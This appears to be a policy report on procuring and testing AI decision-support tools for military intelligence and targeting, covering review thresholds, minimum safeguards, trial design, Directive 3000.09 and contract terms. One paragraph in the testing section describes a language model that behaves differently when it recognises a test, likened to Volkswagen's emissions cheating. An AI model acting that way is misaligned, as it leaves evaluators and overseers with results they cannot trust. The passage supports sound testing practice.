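| Which site to look at next | An analyst loses two minutes | Nobody looks this week | Yes, next week |
| Where to send a drone | The flight is wasted | The drone goes elsewhere | Yes, with another flight |
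| What the intelligence report says | Readers believe in a launcher that isn't there | Readers believe the site is empty | Partly, because some readers won't see the correction |
| Whether to send the reserve | A town further south loses its defenders | The enemy crosses the river | Partly, because the reserve needs 12 hours to return |
| Whether to strike the site | Civilians may die | A launcher may fire on friendly troops | No |

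No single threshold suits all five decisions. A headquarters could send a drone on weak evidence but demand much stronger evidence before a strike.

Some organisations multiply a score for harm by a score for likelihood, which can mislead. On five-point scales, an unlikely death (5 × 1) scores the same as a near-certain waste of two minutes (1 × 5). It is safer to keep the ratings separate and deal with irreversible harms first.

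To trace a hazard, the team starts with the harm and repeatedly asks what would have had to happen just before it. Suppose the commander strikes a farm:

- The farm was on the target list because an officer copied it from the map.
- It was on the map because an analyst passed the flag.
- The analyst passed it because a harvester looked like a launcher and an old record still described the site as military.

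The functions involved are the detector, the review screen, the record of what each site is used for, and the button that copies a map symbol to the target list. The team then does the same for the enemy crossing unopposed, which could happen because a correct flag was still waiting in the review queue. Slower, more careful review makes the first accident less likely but the second more likely, and the team must settle this conflict openly.

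Minimum levels should be few, or there will be nothing left to trade. A function needs one if the law demands it, if its failure could cause irreversible harm, or if people couldn't notice other failures without it. For this tool, three seem justified:

- No site reaches the target list until a person has checked it in full, including what it is used for now.
- The tool never shows an unchecked site as a checked one.
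- Agents' identities stay on systems approved to hold them.

The September instruction on software sets a similar minimum. People must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety, no matter how much time skipping this step would save.

Commentators disagree about whether national policy still sets such minimums. The framework published with the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum prohibited some uses of AI, required more scrutiny of high-impact uses and listed minimum practices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, objects that NSPM-11 has no equivalent (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). Klare considers NSPM-11 more cautious than the Trump administration's earlier policy, partly because it demands "rigorous" testing and evaluation (*U.S. Signals More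 Cautious AI Governance*, 2026). Both can be right, because a requirement to test a system doesn't set the result it must achieve.

### Choosing the threshold

So far, an imagery analyst has spent two minutes on each flag, enough to decide whether to pass it on. Now suppose that some flags could lead to a strike, and that the headquarters wants a full check of every flag. The analyst compares older images, looks for other reporting and finds out what the site is used for, which takes 30 minutes. The team has 150 hours a week for this work and can choose between two thresholds:

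| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True sites flagged, out of 100 | 90 | 75 |
| False flags, out of 9,900 other sites | 495 (5%) | 99 (1%) |
| All flags | 585 | 174 |
| Share of flags that are true | About 15% | About 43% |
| Hours to check every flag | About 293 | 87 |
| True sites found in 150 hours | About 46 | 75 |

The team can check 300 flags in 150 hours, so it finds more true sites with the stricter threshold, even though that threshold flags fewer of them. The looser threshold produces 585 flags, including 90 true sites. The team can check only about half of the flags, so it finds about half of those sites. With the stricter threshold, it checks every flag, finds all 75 flagged true sites and has 63 hours left.

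This result depends on several assumptions:

- Every check takes 30 minutes and gives the right answer.
- Reviewers take the flags in random order.
- Flags that nobody checks have no effect and don't carry over to the next week.
- All 100 sites matter equally.

The random order is the easiest to change. If reviewers start with the highest scores, they first check the same 174 flags that the stricter threshold would have raised. They then have time for 126 of the other 411 flags. Those 411 include 15 true sites, so reviewers would find about five more. The looser threshold now leads to about 80 sites, slightly more than the stricter one. But the first 75 sites take a little over an hour each to find, while the last 15 take nearly 14 hours each.

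Bringing back the two-minute look changes the result even more. A first look at all 585 flags takes 19.5 hours. If careful reviewers pass the 90 true flags and about 50 false ones, checking those 140 in full takes another 70 hours, so the team finds all 90 sites in about 90 hours. If the first look wrongly rejects a tenth of the true flags, the team still finds 81 sites.

The minimum "check every flag in full" forced a choice between a backlog and 15 more missed sites. Changing it to "check every site in full before it reaches the target list" avoids that choice and protects civilians equally well, because a rejected flag can't lead to a strike. Before trading one requirement against another, a buyer should check whether either is stricter than its purpose requires.

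The first look could still be unreliable, because two minutes may be too short to tell a decoy from a launcher and tired reviewers may reject true flags to clear the queue. If the planted cases reveal either problem, the stricter threshold is again the better choice.

### A thousand targets in a day

A minimum time for each check also determines how many people a force needs. If a force has 1,000 proposed targets in a day and each needs a 30-minute check, the checks take 500 hours, which would occupy about 42 people working 12-hour shifts with no breaks or other tasks. A second, independent check would double that number.

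This is a realistic load for a large campaign. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which cites a Washington Post report, the war against Iran involved nearly 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. Staffs can prepare many targets before a war begins, so the number doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. Preparing early is also risky, because a site's use can change between the check and the strike.

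If a cell of 20 people, the size the XVIII Airborne Corps considered sufficient with Maven, had to check 1,000 targets in a day, it would have just over 14 minutes for each. At 30 minutes each, it could check 480. A headquarters in that position has to add people, accept a shorter check or approve fewer targets, and it should choose before the fighting starts.

- Requirement: no target shall reach the commander for approval until a reviewer has completed the full check. The tool shall show how many targets are waiting and how long the oldest has waited.
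- Test: in a 24-hour exercise, 20 reviewers receive 1,000 proposed targets, more than they can check. Testers include 50 with a serious fault, such as a school on the site, near the front of the queue. No unchecked target may reach the commander, and reviewers must find at least 48 of the faults.

The test counts faults because a user could easily leave the screen open for a required 30 minutes without looking at it.

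### Recording who accepted the risk

Every choice leaves some risk, and a named person has to accept it. That person needs authority over hours, staffing and how the output is used. The vendor controls none of these. An analyst shouldn't have to accept a risk that her superiors created by halving the review team.

For the site-scanning tool, the record could be short:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | Looser threshold, a two-minute first look, and a full check before the target list |
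| Remaining risk | About ten sites a week get no flag, and the first look may reject some true flags |
| Rejected option | Stricter threshold, which would leave about 25 sites without a flag |
| Objection | One imagery analyst thinks two minutes is too short where there is farm machinery |
| Accepted by | The head of intelligence at the headquarters, by name, with the date |
| Reopen if | The model changes, review time falls below 90 hours a week, or reviewers reject more than one in ten planted true sites |

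People probably neglect the last row most often. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). Four said their requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and a sample of 10 is too small to represent the rest.

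Six of the ten officials said that their teams had identified risks in operational use. Identifying risks is useful because a team can then decide what to do about them. The other four teams may have safer projects, or they may not have looked for risks yet. The teams also had little help, because the office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten positions by February.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

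The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets out who must review autonomous weapons. The original version defined autonomous weapon systems and required a demanding review by senior officials before anyone developed one, with exemptions for some kinds, such as cyber weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that this version banned nothing and never used the phrase "human in the loop", though many people believe the directive requires one.

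NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The department had not released it by late September, according to IANS, and no public announcement appears to have followed by 2 December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that day a series of deadlines for a new command for uncrewed systems, but none was for the revised directive. The department may have finished the update without publishing it. In April, it approved a revised targeting doctrine without disclosing it publicly, as Bloomberg later discovered (NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*).

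IAPS points out that the 2023 version covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems but not decision support. It would therefore not cover either invented tool, even if a staff used it to choose targets. Whether the update will close this gap is unknown. Small Wars Journal summarizes the order as ensuring that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, which gives little reason to expect new rules for tools that only make recommendations.

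IAPS wants the directive to cover these tools. It proposes that one named person be accountable for each engagement that involves them, that people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, and that legal review be mandatory. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides what to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Researchers at the National Defense University also consider the directive too limited for current AI (INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*).

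Which software the rule covers depends on the definition of "autonomous weapons," and people don't agree on one, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. If the rule applies only when software acts without approval, a vendor could avoid it by adding an "approve" button. But if it applies to all software that informs a commander, senior officials would have to review translation tools and fuel calculators. Judging by the table of decisions, it would be better to apply the strictest review to any function whose output informs a decision to strike. Until the Pentagon adopts a rule like that, a buyer has to write it into the requirements.

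### The dispute over speed and risk

DiMolfetta reports that CIA director John Ratcliffe wants the agency to take "smart risks" and move fast. The site-scanning example supports his view. Without the tool, analysts with 150 hours can look at 4,500 of the 10,000 sites for two minutes each. They would see about 45 of the 100 sites with new equipment and have no time left for full checks. With the tool and the first look, they find 90. If the tool works as well in the field as it did in the test, each week of delay means at least 45 more sites missed. If it catches only 40 sites in winter, the headquarters would have done better to wait.

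In a memo on defences against drones, the Pentagon tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and requires anyone who refuses a request to sign an explanation (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). The department's announcement adds that the memo doesn't authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*). The memo doesn't cover decision support, but buyers of these tools could borrow its approach. They would consider the risk of delay only once a tool met the minimum levels, and require a signature from whoever approves a tool as well as from whoever refuses it.

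The April targeting doctrine takes the case for speed much further, suggesting that the pace of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

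Humanitarian organisations start from the duties that the law places on people who attack, including the duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) sets out the concerns about autonomous weapons:

- The International Committee of the Red Cross warns that unpredictable effects make it hard to comply with these rules.
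- The UN human rights office questions whether machines can make the complex assessments that the law requires.
- Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the others.

States meeting in Geneva in November agreed only to keep working for two more years. Before that, the United States and Russia had forced negotiators to remove a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to the report IANS relays.

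These arguments apply only partly to decision support, because a person still approves each strike, but the part about precautions still holds. If a tool proposes 1,000 targets a day to people who can check 480, either the other 520 wait or somebody approves them without the care that the law requires. A limit on pace is therefore the more relevant humanitarian demand for these tools, and a headquarters can calculate it from its own staffing. Supporters of speed could object that an unchecked target may be a launcher about to fire, which is a good reason to check that target first and to have more reviewers.

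The two sides disagree less about drafts, translations and drone flights than the general arguments suggest. People can correct a bad draft, but not a strike on a school. Small Wars Journal observes that NSPM-11 treats speed and safety as processes that can run in parallel. That seems reasonable for the first two rows of the table of decisions, but the minimum levels for a strike have to come first.

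### When to leave a function out

Sometimes no setting is good enough, and the right result is to leave a function out. Any one of these findings should be sufficient:

- The function can't meet a minimum level with the people and time available.
- Nobody can check its output before acting on it, and the harm would be irreversible.
- Nobody can devise a test that would reveal whether it works.
- Nobody with the necessary authority will sign for the remaining risk.

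In the site-scanning tool, the button that copies a map symbol to the target list is a clear candidate for removal. It saves perhaps a minute, but it could let a wrongly flagged site be struck without the full check. If the button were removed, an officer would have to enter the site by hand and attach the completed check. The planning tool's scope already excludes predicting whether the enemy will cross. Such a forecast would also fail on testing, because too few past crossings resemble this one to establish whether "70 per cent" was right.

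A headquarters can usually leave out one function without rejecting the whole tool, and a function that is unsuitable in one place can be acceptable in another. For example, a headquarters with 10 reviewers might leave out automatic target proposals, even though one with 50 reviewers could use them safely.

Staff who need a function that the team has refused to include may find another way to get it. If officers paste reports into an unapproved chatbot to get a forecast, the headquarters has replaced a risk it could measure with one it can't see. The record should therefore include why the team left the function out, what people should do instead, and what evidence would change the decision.

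## Testing the tool before and after it is fielded

The evidence that could restore a rejected function, or remove one already in use, comes mostly from tests. For the invented site-scanning tool, it makes sense to run four kinds, starting with the cheapest, so that a bad model fails before it takes up analysts' time:

1. Run the model alone on stored images whose true state the testers know.
2. Run the whole tool on a realistic week of data.
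3. Compare analysts who use the tool with analysts who don't.
4. Hold a full exercise and plant failures in it.

### What each test can show

The first test can cover thousands of images overnight, so it is the best way to compare two versions of a model. But its result is only an estimate. If the model flags 90 of 100 sites with new equipment, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83 to 94 per cent. The images also have to be new to the vendor. Under US government guidance on buying AI, which GAO describes, test data should be inaccessible to the vendor and as similar as possible to the data in use. According to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, NIST, the US standards institute, is applying part of this idea in a programme that grades models on data reserved for the purpose.

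Stored images usually have fewer faults than a live feed, so in the second test the complete tool runs alongside normal work for a week while nobody acts on its output. Testers can then see whether images arrive late, carry the wrong date or show only cloud, and how the tool responds. They may also find that the model doesn't suit the region. Officials at FEMA, the US disaster agency, noticed that a model for finding damaged buildings in aerial images struggled to distinguish types of dwelling. They expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images.

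Only the third test shows whether people do better with the tool than they did before. A score for the model alone can't show this. The US Department of Veterans Affairs retired a program that searched survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts because it didn't improve on existing methods enough to justify the extra cost.

An exercise also tests what happens between people, such as the handover from analyst to staff, a broken communications link, or an officer who phones instead of looking at the map. But a staff may manage only 20 runs, which is too few to measure how often rare failures occur.

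### Why a good model score doesn't settle the matter

A better model can make the team's results worse. Suppose a new version of the site-scanning tool still flags 90 true sites but halves the false flags, from 495 to about 248. With the old version, careful reviewers rejected 90 per cent of the false flags, so about 50 reached the all-source analyst. If the cleaner output leads reviewers to check less carefully and reject only 70 per cent, about 74 will reach the analyst.

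The opposite can also happen when a weaker model makes obvious mistakes. A high rating on the tradecraft scorecard doesn't guarantee better reports either, since the analysts who used the higher-rated version of READIT didn't write better ones.

### A trial for the site-scanning tool

A trial is more informative if it uses a set of sites that analysts can search in full, with or without the tool. In a trial on all 10,000 sites, the tool would easily come out ahead because nobody can look at them all by hand, and the results would obscure how the tool affects analysts' attention. The figures in this trial are invented.

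Twenty-four imagery analysts each work two four-hour sessions, one with the tool and one without it. Twelve of them, chosen at random, start with the tool. The test compares each analyst's work with the tool to the same analyst's work without it. Practice may have favoured the tool in the Air Force's first experiment, and splitting the order prevents that here.

Each session covers 120 past sites whose true state the testers know. The testers prepare two equally difficult sets of sites and use each set equally often with and without the tool.

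| Sites in one session | Number | With new equipment |
|---|---|---|
| The tool flags them | 60 | 9 |
| The tool doesn't flag them | 60 | 6 |

In the trial, as in an ordinary week, 15 per cent of the flags are true. The six missed sites are errors planted by testers, because misses are so rare in an ordinary week that testers would otherwise learn nothing about errors of omission. Testers also give ten of the 51 false flags very high scores to see whether analysts rely on the score or the image.

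The analyst marks each site as "new equipment", "nothing new" or "can't tell". Twice in each session the screens go blank, and she answers six questions about the area, two at each level of awareness. The pass marks are as follows:

| Measure | What testers count | Pass mark with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Sites with new equipment that analysts report, weighted to match an ordinary week | At least 5 more per 100 than without the tool |
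| Time | Minutes to finish all 120 sites, including checks | At least 20 per cent less than without the tool |
| Reliance on wrong output | False flags that analysts accept | No more than 10 per cent |
| Reliance on a missing flag | Missed sites that analysts find | At most 10 percentage points fewer than without the tool |
| Rejection of right output | True flags that analysts reject | No more than 5 per cent |
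| Awareness | Correct answers at each level | At most 5 percentage points fewer than without the tool |

The tool has to meet every mark. The head of intelligence, who will accept the remaining risk, signs the table before the first session, because once the results are in, someone can nearly always find a measure on which the tool did well.

The weighting can change whether the tool appears to help or harm. Suppose analysts report 97 per cent of the true flags and 25 per cent of the missed sites with the tool, and 80 per cent of both without it. In the trial, they find about 10 of the 15 sites with the tool and 12 without it, so the tool looks harmful. But the trial contains a much larger share of missed sites than an ordinary week, when the tool flags 90 of the 100 true sites. At the same rates, analysts would find about 90 of those sites with the tool and 80 without it, if they had time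 to open every site.

The tool passes on accuracy but fails the trial because the analysts found 80 per cent of the equipment at the planted sites when working alone, and only 25 per cent when they could see that the tool hadn't flagged it. The developers could change the screen and repeat the trial with new images, but the pass mark should stay the same.

Twenty-four analysts is a fairly small sample. Suppose the difference between a person's two scores has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of ten percentage points. The average for 24 people then has a margin of error of about four points either way, and the average for eight people has a margin of more than eight. The margin should count against the tool, because otherwise a bad tool could pass a small trial by luck. With eight people, the tool would fail the awareness mark even if their average score hadn't changed.

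### How many trials are enough

Testers need a different calculation for errors that almost never happen. If a tool fails at a rate *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 per cent and 300 trials, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. A tool with a higher failure rate would probably fail at least once in 300 trials, so 300 trials without a failure support the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

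Getting below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials. As a shortcut, testers can divide three by the number of trials. A single failure raises the number considerably:

| Failures seen | Trials needed to support a rate below 1% | Trials needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 475 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |

Testers have to set the number of trials in advance. If they keep adding trials after each failure until the overall result looks good, the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds.

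Even 3,000 trials without a failure are only enough to support an error rate of about 0.1 per cent. For a force that considers 1,000 targets a day, that rate could mean one wrong target every day. Supporting a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, which is more than any headquarters can run. For rare, grave errors, a safeguard that doesn't depend on a low error rate is more useful than another month of testing. One such safeguard is to remove the button that copies map symbols to the target list. Testers can confirm in an afternoon that no site can then be added to the list without a completed check.

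The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 images show ten sites on 30 days each. If the model always gets a given site right or always gets it wrong, the testers have in effect run only ten trials, and ten successes support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 26 per cent. Usually, results from the same site are related but not identical. Statisticians measure how alike the results within a group are with a correlation, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), and divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1) × correlation, where *m* is the size of each group. With groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.2, they divide by 6.8, so 300 images count as roughly 44 independent trials and the failure rate could be close to 7 per cent.

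The same problem affects trials with people. In the user trial, analysts using the tool make 144 decisions about missed sites, but these decisions involve only 12 sites and 24 analysts. A vendor who reports a million test images should have to say how many places, seasons and sensors those images cover.

### Practical obstacles

Much of the best test data is classified, and the vendor's engineers may not have the clearance to see it. If they don't, the government has to run the tests on its own network and can tell the vendor only the scores and the types of error, perhaps with unclassified images that show the same problem. The engineers will find faults harder to fix because they can't see the data that exposed them.

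Testers also have few images whose contents are known for certain. Two analysts may agree that an image shows a launcher under a net and both be wrong. An army can create some verified images by parking its own vehicles at chosen sites and photographing them, but those vehicles may not look like the enemy's. Artificial images are easy to produce, but a model can do well on them and badly on real ones.

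Users with security clearances are few and busy. Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people for *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, a study of software that schedules a worldwide network of telescopes for the US Space Force. Some worked in a facility that didn't permit recording, so the researchers relied on handwritten notes. The interviewees' listed experience ranged from nine months to 40 years. If a trial split that few people into a group with the tool and a group without it, chance could easily put most of the veterans in one group. Testing everyone both with and without the tool avoids this, but it doesn't reduce the margin of error enough.

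Vendors may also replace a model every few months, sometimes before users have finished testing the previous one. Government policy adds to the pace. NSPM-11 gave agencies 120 days to update their buying procedures for the "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models from several vendors, according to the White House.

Finally, software may behave differently when somebody is testing it. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the laboratory emissions test and cut pollution properly only then, as US regulators revealed in 2015. A language model can learn in training to respond differently to prompts that look like a test, without being deliberately programmed to, and invented place names or unusually tidy questions may be enough to trigger the difference. Testers can make this less likely by using real formats and mixing test cases into ordinary work. They should also compare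 the error rate in the test with the rate in use. A large gap means that the test result no longer describes the tool, though the cause may be a change in the data rather than the model recognising the test.

### What to test again after a change

Repeating everything after every update would be expensive. The user trial alone takes 192 hours of analysts' time, and each repetition needs new images because people remember the old ones. What to repeat depends on the change:

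| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model or version | The model alone, the realistic week and the reviewers' qualification test, every time; the user trial if the scores, explanations or types of error differ |
| New satellite, sensor or data supplier | The realistic week, the threshold, and how often each score proves right |
| New region, season or enemy equipment | The model on local images, then the user trial |
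| New mission, such as proposing strikes instead of drone flights | All four tests and the legal review |
| New screen or fewer reviewers | The user trial |

Testers can save time by running a new version beside the old one for a week and examining only the sites on which the two disagree. Both versions might flag 585 sites and catch 90 true ones, yet the new one might miss the ten nearest the river. This comparison won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so testers still need the sites with known answers.

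The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, runs the same set of tests on the leading models over time. Its officials told GAO that they need the results to judge whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices.

### What to log in use

Tests before fielding cover only the situations that somebody thought of. Once the tool is in use, four kinds of event are worth recording, each with the model version, the score and the date of the image:

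| Event | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Override | A reviewer rejects a flag | Types of false flag, and changes in how closely people check |
| Correction | A later report shows that a launcher was a harvester | How far the mistake travelled and who acted on it |
| Near miss | An officer notices a school on a site just before approval | Which safeguard worked, and which earlier ones didn't |
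| Complaint | An analyst says the list takes too long to load | A missing requirement, or a reason why people avoid the tool |

Of the usual 585 flags, careful reviewers reject about 76 per cent, while reviewers who rely heavily on the tool reject about 59 per cent. A falling override rate is therefore a warning that reviewers may be relying more on the tool, but it could also mean that a new model raises fewer false flags. The weekly planted cases help to show which is happening.

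Misses rarely appear in a log, because even random checks of unflagged sites seldom find one. The unit has to learn about misses from other sources, such as an agent's report of launchers at a site the tool did not flag, and someone has to record that the tool missed them.

A log is useful only if other people can learn from it. The FEMA officials who noticed that their model had trouble with dwellings didn't document what they had told the vendor, although the agency kept using that vendor for another year. GAO found that none of the four agencies whose purchases it examined collected such lessons systematically, and all four agreed to start.

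### The state of official test methods

NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. No public version appears to have been released by early December. The agencies may still have met the deadline, because the memorandum requires them only to submit the methods for White House review, at suitable levels of classification, with publication "where appropriate". The memorandum also includes plans for a test range for national security AI, if Congress funds it.

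Existing US guidance is more specific about how to test than about what result is good enough. A Pentagon manual of December 2024 covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, meaning tests with typical users in realistic conditions. It is mainly for programmes that the Pentagon's test director oversees, so a small tool that a unit buys for itself may never be tested under it. Under the UK's JSP 936, teams are expected to plan verification and validation and to keep monitoring a system in use, but they choose the error rates and sample sizes themselves. A universal test is unlikely to fill the gap soon. NIST officials told GAO that AI services are too varied and complex for well-defined universal tests to exist yet.

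Audits suggest that the Pentagon has too few people to apply its AI principles. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) reports 378 AI uses across the department in February 2026. The chief AI office sets the guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out. Of 64 planned steps towards responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council in which officials share solutions didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that time.

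The director of the GAO review told KJZZ that the department's principles for responsible AI come from a memo and aren't binding. The department agreed to GAO's recommendations on the council and on staffing, but the office had said it was unlikely to fill its vacancies during a reorganisation. In November the office became the "Super Intelligence Office", with the same mission and programmes (Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026)). Weak testing predates these AI tools. A GAO official said in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) that the problems had persisted for 35 years, through many administrations.

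Until the official methods appear, a buyer has to write its own tests and pass marks.

### From requirement to contract term

Users' requirements bind a vendor only if they are in the contract. Pentagon officials told GAO that the department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities quickly, and then couldn't hold vendors to account for their weekly deliveries. They have since added measures of model performance to the planned follow-on contracts. They also gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger purchases.

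Using an existing contract saves time but can limit the terms an agency can set. FEMA used one to meet a deadline for a tool that helps write disaster plans, and couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the award. FEMA also hadn't obtained the data rights it needed to share its damage-mapping tool's results with other agencies.

For the site-scanning tool, the main terms might be these:

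| What the buyer needs | Contract term |
|---|---|
| Proof that the tool meets its requirements | The government runs the acceptance tests on its own images, and part of the payment depends on a pass |
| Secret test data | The vendor may neither see the test images nor train on them |
| Time to retest | The vendor gives 60 days' notice of any change to the model and keeps the old version running until the new one passes |
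| A usable record | The government owns the logs and corrections and can export them |
| A quick remedy | The unit can return to the previous version within an hour, and the vendor explains any serious error within five days |

The contract term requiring notice of changes implements NSPM-11's ban on material changes without the government's approval. The memorandum doesn't define a material change, so a vendor could consider a retrained detector routine maintenance. Requiring notice of every change is safer because it lets the government decide which ones matter. The contract also has to specify who is responsible for the quality of the data.

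Recent Pentagon templates show how a broad principle can become an enforceable contract term. The department issued guidance in October to support President Trump's demands for "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes the template wording. Vendors may have to supply documentation and a way to report bad outputs, and they have 15 business days to answer a written notice. Compliance is a material term, so the department has grounds to act if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

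A buyer could use the same procedures for missed launchers. The principles are harder to test. "Truth-seeking" includes acknowledging uncertainty, as the tradecraft standards do, but a contract still needs a countable measure, such as how many of 200 sentences the linked sources support. Fifteen business days is also far too long for a staff with 24 hours to decide, so the unit needs its own way to switch the function off. It isn't clear how far the templates apply to intelligence tools. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, the White House budget office rules behind the templates don't bind national security systems, though they encourage agencies to follow them where practicable.

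Contracts can also end for reasons unrelated to performance. NSPM-11 directs agencies to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Crowell & Moring takes this to include companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. A buyer whose tool depends on one supplier's model should therefore test a second model in advance.

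Some requirements don't belong in the vendor's contract. The result of the user trial depends on the tool, the reviewers and their working hours. The buyer can make the next order conditional on a pass and require the vendor to help redesign the screen after a failure. But if the trial goes badly because the unit has halved its review team, the unit has to fix that itself.
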